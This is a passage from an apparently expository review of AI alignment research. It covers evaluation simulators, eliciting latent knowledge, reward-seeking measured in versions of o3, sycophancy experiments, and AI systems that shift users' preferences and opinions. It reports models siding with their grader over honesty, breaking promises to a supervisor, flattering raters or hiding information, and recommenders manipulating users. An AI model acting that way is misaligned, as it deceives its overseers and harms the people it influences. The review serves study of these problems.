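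The theorem depends mostly on its indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. Given that condition and the tie in training, it follows quickly that developers cannot rule out the evaluation simulator, though not that the simulator is likely. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a learning algorithm that uses only behaviour could still reliably favour honest systems, and if developers knew that it did, the training strategy would not be indifferent in the theorem's sense.

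### Adding cases that break the tie

Developers could also try to remove the ambiguity by choosing better training cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, and rewards range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward. Ordinary training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

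They propose choosing the mazes where the mouse's regret is greatest. A mouse that ignored the cheese would then face many mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if training gets within ε of the best possible result on this worst-case measure, the mouse will be within ε of the best average reward for any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, regret-based methods misgeneralised less than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

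The proof assumes that developers can train on the mazes that separate the two goals and that the reward is reliable there. For the code-judging system, somebody would need correct labels for flaws that the engineer can't find.

A programmer who planted a flaw would know the right label even if the engineer missed it. Christiano and colleagues consider the same idea for the vault, where a trusted person tampers with the camera and tries to fool other people. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would be penalized, but one that imitated an ideal human observer might not be. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, this reporter would check all 100 and catch every trick a human operator devised. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand and label harder cases, but a reporter might then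 learn to simulate people working with assistants.

### Biases in what systems learn

Real training algorithms favour some solutions over others, and developers may be able to learn which. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal object, and others on one and then another. Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. Simple scores for each object predicted which one an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and a preference from the first stage of training often survived the second.

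Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A similar model for honesty would violate the indifference condition, because developers would know which kind of system to expect. But a preference for shapes over colours in small image networks is weak evidence about whether a large language model will learn to report its beliefs or simulate an evaluator.

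Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would favour the direct translator. One candidate penalises complexity, because a human simulator must contain a model of how a person thinks, while a translator only has to match each human concept to how it appears in the predictor. But the predictor can grow while the human model stays the same size, so translation may eventually become the more complicated task.

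Penalising computation time looked more promising to them. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has reached, while the simulator has to reason through the scene again as a person would. This advantage disappears if the training questions require little human reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses outside proposals for ELK, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

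### Using information from inside the system

Christiano and colleagues think using information beyond behaviour "seems necessary". Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal activity, could provide feedback for training. If developers could identify a system's beliefs, they could reward it for reporting those beliefs, even when they did not know the truth themselves.

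Finding a model's beliefs is difficult, though, and *two challenges for elk* stresses the problem of distinguishing them from its other representations. Suppose researchers train a probe, a small program that reads a network's activity, to detect whether code is correct. The probe might instead detect whether the engineer would approve the code, because correctness and approval match for every labelled program. The original ambiguity would then remain, because researchers couldn't tell which of the two the probe was detecting.

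Behaviour can partly check stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability and then examines its actions. If the actions carry information about the outcome that the stated probability lacks, that probability cannot be the belief of a rational agent taking those actions. Passing the test does not prove the report truthful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its answers. For the best models, a single stated probability recovers more than 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. This is encouraging evidence that capable models' reports fit the rest of their behaviour, but a consistent evaluation simulator could show the same pattern.

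### Evidence that models follow their graders

A grader is the process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one case it describes, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. Stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

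Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt is an unreliable test, because a model may recognise the test and adjust its answer. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI instead used further training to change models' beliefs about those preferences. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. A model that acts to satisfy the grader should change its style when the grader's supposed preference changes, even though the other party prefers the opposite.

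One experiment compared four versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader increased from the early versions to the late ones. Preferences between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the figures for an honesty test. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to complete its task. The documents describe a grader that rewards either completing the task or being honest, and describe OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other.

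| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the researchers had tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version would have looked more honest than the early one. Its low rate of broken promises depended on that belief, and reversing the belief made it break its promise most of the time.

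Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested models that the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. In one of these models, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15.

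The increase during o3's training was clear in only two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two, and the results come mostly from coding tasks. They also don't isolate the situation in Theorem 5.2, because o3's graders were presumably imperfect, and a grader's predictable mistakes directly reward following the grader. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that ordinary reinforcement learning naturally favours the intended goal whenever a grader-focused goal scores equally well. Højmark and colleagues add that even a model trained with a perfect grader might lack the right goal in situations where nobody is grading.

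### Telling the system which evaluator to satisfy

If a system is likely to learn to predict its evaluator, developers could try describing a better evaluator to it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they ask the model to respond as if a better evaluator, unlike any in the training examples, were judging it.

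In one experiment, a model with about 7 billion parameters judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. The value of *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and a description of the evaluator stated how suggestible they were. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned less than telling the truth when *s* was 0.7 and more when it was 1.3. At the end, the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

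| Training | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No descriptions | 47.9% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% |

The last figure averages nine training runs with very different results. In six, the model learned to follow the descriptions, and in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before.

In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles with descriptions of their slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. Its writing was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop. The researchers take this result to show only the direction of the effect, partly because the AI judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles.

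The method uses a system's ability to model evaluators instead of trying to suppress it. If the system correctly imagined an evaluator who knew everything, satisfying that evaluator would mean telling the truth. But no training example shows what such an evaluator would approve, and a system judging difficult code might imagine only a very careful engineer. Theorem 5.2 would still apply. The experiments also tested abilities the models probably already had, since small language models can add single digits, and so provide less evidence about questions that no person can check.

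### The Scientist AI reply

In Bengio's Scientist AI, "the engineer approved this code" and "this code is correct" are separate statements, and the posterior can give them very different probabilities, even for code nobody has labelled. A system that matched the posterior on every question would therefore not be an evaluation simulator.

Bengio and colleagues say that this turns the usual problem of generalising beyond the training data into an optimisation problem of how closely training can approach the posterior. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers. The optimistic case and the impossibility result differ on whether training can bring the system close to the posterior on statements whose truth nobody can check.

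Part of the design is meant to help with this. If the Explainer outputs the reason "the counter overflows after a million steps", and the Predictor assigns it a high probability but still classifies the program as correct, the inconsistency should worsen the training score. People can also inspect the Explainer's reasons.

Bengio and colleagues say that this only partially mitigates the problem and that ELK is "not fully resolved", since a network could give coherent reasons while using unspoken information to steer important answers. They argue that their safety guarantee does not require a full solution, because the harms it covers would need many coordinated errors or very large ones, which should be rare. This is a better defence against hidden goals than against imitation of human judgement. An evaluation simulator could make coordinated errors without any plan, because they would all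 come from the same human blind spots. How rare such predictors are would depend on whether the system had learned to separate facts from what people say about them.

### What a definition adds when training cannot use it

An exact definition of "correct code" determines whether the trained system has failed, even if the training score depends only on the engineer's labels. If the target were whatever the engineer would approve, the evaluation simulator would be perfectly aligned, and the honest system would be wrong about the last program in the table. If correctness is defined independently of the engineer's approval, the honest system is right about that program and the simulator is wrong.

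Researchers could also use formal verification to design better tests. They could find flaws in programs that the engineer had approved, keep those programs out of training, and see how the system judged them. An evaluation simulator would approve them. A system that rejected them might be honest, or it might have learned to predict both the engineer and the verifier, so the test would provide less evidence about how it would judge flaws the verifier cannot detect.

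Sometimes developers can use the definition itself to give feedback during training. A sound proof checker applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar proofs, so it lacks the blind spots that Theorem 5.2 requires. The system could still learn some other goal that earned the same score, but developers can run the checker on every proof it produces after training and reject those that fail, without knowing why the system produces valid proofs. The robot's owner has no comparable way to check whether an action matches what she would want after careful reflection, so she has to depend much more on what the robot learned.

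## Whether the target stays the same

Suppose that in January the robot learned exactly what its owner wanted done with her papers. By June she may want something else, partly because she has lived with the robot for five months. Anyone judging in June whether the robot is aligned has to decide whether her January or June wishes count.

Großmann calls this the dynamic problem of specification, alongside the normative problem of deciding what should count and the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. Societies also change. Views about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago may be unacceptable today. A perfect record of the owner's wishes for every day of the year would remove much of the epistemic problem, but it would not show which day's wishes the robot should follow.

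### Judging before or after the outcome

We could avoid choosing a date by waiting to judge an AI by how things turn out. Großmann objects that "misaligned" would then become a label for any failure. An intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome someone would have endorsed, and nobody can observe it directly. If people decide which of these they meant only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any harm as unintended.

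Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000. People could reasonably have called the system aligned, given what they knew and intended at the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging the same act by its results would make it misaligned. The verdict would also depend on when someone made it. If Transformers helped cure a disease in one decade and start a war in the next, the system would go from aligned to misaligned long after it had finished its work.

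Negligence law deals with a similar difficulty by judging an action by what people could have known at the time. Großmann wants people to assess alignment the same way, against a target they fixed beforehand. An aligned system can then cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. Someone still has to decide whose knowledge counts, because a very capable AI might foresee harm that no person could.

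This works well for a single act like an invention, but less well for an assistant that someone uses for years, because the assistant can change the intentions people use to judge it.

### Preferences that an AI can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either what she wanted earlier or what she wants now.

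Their mathematical model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. The standard model has a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the AI's action *a*ₜ at step *t* can affect both the next state of the world, *s*ₜ₊₁, and the next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁. The AI's total reward over *H* steps is

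Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),

and a definition of alignment has to state which θ to use at each step. If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues consider it the natural choice, although judging each step by the θ at that step can still favour a different one. If no policy is best under every θ, they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy videos. A day of these videos makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next day, and a day without them turns him back. Ordinary Bob values a day of the videos at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist values it at +100. Suppose a day without them is worth 0 to him either way, and the system runs for ten days.

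If Bob starts out ordinary, then by his initial preferences, showing the videos every day for ten days is worth 10 × (−100) = −1,000 and never showing them is worth 0. By the preferences he has after those ten days, showing them every day is worth 10 × 100 = 1,000. If we judge each day by his preferences on that day, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. His initial preferences therefore favour never showing the videos, while the other two standards favour showing them every day.

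The table applies all eight of the definitions that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Preferences that count | Best policy if Bob starts ordinary | Best policy if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| His initial ones | never show | always show |
| Each day's own | always show | always show |
| His final ones | always show | always show |
| Each day's own, planning only one day ahead | never show | always show |
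| Those he would have had each day without the system | never show | show on the first day only |
| Each day's own, with no influence on them allowed | never show | never show |
| One set that the designer picks | depends on the pick | depends on the pick |
| All of them, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | never show | never show |

Judging by each day's own preferences rewards the system for turning Bob into someone who is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove that if influencing a person leads to a higher average reward than is possible without influence, the best policy over a long enough period will influence them. They think recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to judging by each day's preferences. Judging by final preferences is worse, because influencing Bob can increase the reward even if the system has only one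 day. Training on human ratings can resemble this, since raters compare answers after reading them, and a model can earn a better rating by flattering the raters or hiding information.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out ordinary. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Using initial preferences can also lead an AI to change someone into a person who hates the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him. He then dislikes living as a poet. An AI that served his initial ambition would keep him writing poetry indefinitely. So would an AI that served the preferences he would have had without it, because he would still want to be a poet.

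Planning only one day ahead removes some reasons to influence people, but it ignores delayed harms. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait even if this makes users stop trusting it. The two definitions under which the system never shows Bob the videos avoid these failures, but often by leaving the AI nothing useful to do. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the last definition in the table, add the condition that no other acceptable policy is better for some preferences and worse for none. They acknowledge that doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies.

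We can't tell from the numbers alone which definition is right. If the example were about running instead of videos, the same numbers would describe someone who hates running at first and comes to love it, and many people would be glad of a system that got them started. Better data would not settle the matter either, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows all the possible preferences and how they change. All but one of the definitions in the table are exact enough to be part of a formal specification, and the last becomes exact once the designer makes the choice it leaves open. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

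### When deployment shifts the standard

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, notes that traffic predictions can defeat themselves. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may all take it. Großmann extends the idea to alignment, using the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions change the preferences and values that people later use to judge it. For instance, widespread use of AI might make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own.

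This differs from a feedback loop that only distorts the data. Großmann describes research on predictive policing in which sending more officers to an area leads them to observe more crime there, so a program sends still more officers. The program's estimate of crime can become badly wrong, but the real crime rate remains a standard for correcting it. But when an AI changes what people want, even an accurate, up-to-date survey of their wishes will include the change.

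Suppose the robot's owner wants to keep 80% of her papers and the robot keeps 40%. After a few months she has moved a quarter of the way towards the robot's habits and wants to keep 70%. The developers retrain the robot on her latest ratings, and it now keeps 70% too. An audit would find that a gap of 40 percentage points had closed. The robot moved 30 points and the owner moved 10, but nobody could tell this from her current wishes alone.

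### Measured effects on people's views

Conversations with AI can measurably change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked to a language model instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Conversations with leading models such as GPT-4.5 moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, while telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

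Moral judgements may also be open to influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and raise those below it.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
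|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot discussed something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. However, the sample was small, and high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise when people answer again. The average in the neutral condition stayed steady, but it would not show this effect because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this effect as an explanation. The chatbot had much less consistent effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

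An AI can shift people's attitudes without arguing with them. In the experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Those who used it moved towards its position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics.

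Recommender systems have also changed opinions outside the laboratory. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and switching away from it had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen explains in a summary that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. It also reports that opinions on current issues changed but party loyalties did not, perhaps because loyalties take longer to shift. So the experiment is better evidence that AI changes opinions than that it changes deeper values.

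People also change their minds without AI's influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some cases in at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some participants came to consider fewer factors, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. When a participant's answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, models trained on that person's choices became less accurate over time.

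### Fixing the target at a date

The simplest reply is to choose a date and have the AI pursue the values people had then, as Kosoy's PreDCA does. But the AI may still change someone as a side effect of pursuing their old goal, as Derek's case shows.

A date alone does not specify the target. The kidney study repeated cases within sessions as well as between them, so even "her values on 1 January" needs a rule for conflicting answers given on one day. The specification also needs a rule for when a person later learns something that would have changed their mind. Definitions based on extrapolated values try to cover this by specifying a procedure for reflection rather than the opinions themselves. They still need a starting date, because the procedure has to begin with somebody's actual attitudes, which an AI may already have influenced.

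### Rules for acceptable change

Values could also be allowed to change as long as they change in the right way. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, have the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing over time, subject to limits on how it may affect that person. One limit compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

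Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where *d* is some measure of distance. The total of Δ(*t*) over time must stay within a budget *B*, and no single Δ(*t*) may exceed a maximum δ.

Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracy videos starts at 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 and would stay there without a recommender, but the recommender raises it by 2 points a week for ten weeks. If the baseline is no recommender, the weekly gaps are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, which total 110. If the baseline is a typical rival that would have raised his interest by 1 point a week, the gaps total 55. A budget of 100 rules out the recommender under the first baseline and allows it under the second.

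The formula also misses some kinds of influence. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they are from the baseline at any one time. A limit of 20 points allows a jump of 20 points in a week as well as a slow drift of the same size. Because the formula compares averages, a system could also toss a coin and push Bob hard in one direction or the other without changing his expected preferences.

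Another of their rules requires that people still endorse what happened when they look back at the end of the period. Bob the conspiracy theorist might well do so, so this rule has the same weakness as final preferences. Their rule against increasing people's factual errors would protect him better if the videos contain falsehoods. It would also restrict much of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, since the more persuasive models made less accurate claims. But Kanwal and Tran apply this rule only to factual error, so a chatbot could still change someone's moral views with arguments that contain no false statements.

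Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of each limit for others to choose. They also accept that comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is a poor guide when those people's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. In such cases, a large change may be what would help.

### Keeping the target open

Others, such as Spizzirri, who objects to closed specifications, would leave the target open to revision. The kidney study supports this to some extent, since a model that nobody updates becomes less accurate for people whose judgements change. But updating on people's latest answers does not protect them from influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that if developers retrained Bob's recommender after he had become a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

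An open target therefore needs rules about who can revise it and which revisions count. For example, the robot's owner might be allowed to change its instructions at any time, but only after seeing a record of what she wanted before and how the robot had behaved since. Somebody would have to decide how long the record should be and what the robot should do if she still disagreed with her earlier instructions.

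### Whether truth moves in the same way

Facts change, but this causes much less trouble for a system that aims at truth, because adding the date to a statement settles which fact it concerns. "Bob dislikes conspiracy videos on 1 March" stays true or false whatever he thinks in June. For a system that serves Bob's values, somebody also has to decide which date's preferences should guide it. The Bayesian posterior changes whenever new data arrive, but by a rule its designers fixed in advance.

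Predictions that affect their own outcomes, like the forecast that could start a bank run, are a harder case. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to them. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct forecast can still exist if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of a traffic jam makes the real probability 0.9 − 0.8*p*. A forecast of 10% would make the real probability 82%, and a forecast of 90% would make it 18%, but a forecast of 50% would be right.

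Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can efficiently find well-calibrated forecasts of this kind, even if the outcome does not depend continuously on the forecast. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. So a forecaster can meet this standard of correctness even when its forecasts affect the outcome.

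Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be very poor. Suppose people are so suggestible that their chance of liking a channel always equals the published prediction. Predicting 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but would give no information about who will like it. Predicting 100% would be right every time, and so would predicting 0%. As with the bank, accuracy doesn't determine which to choose, and here whoever chooses decides what people will like.

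The standard of correctness stays fixed only if developers use truth itself. If they use raters' approval as a stand-in, an AI that persuades the raters of something false changes which answers its next round of training will reward.
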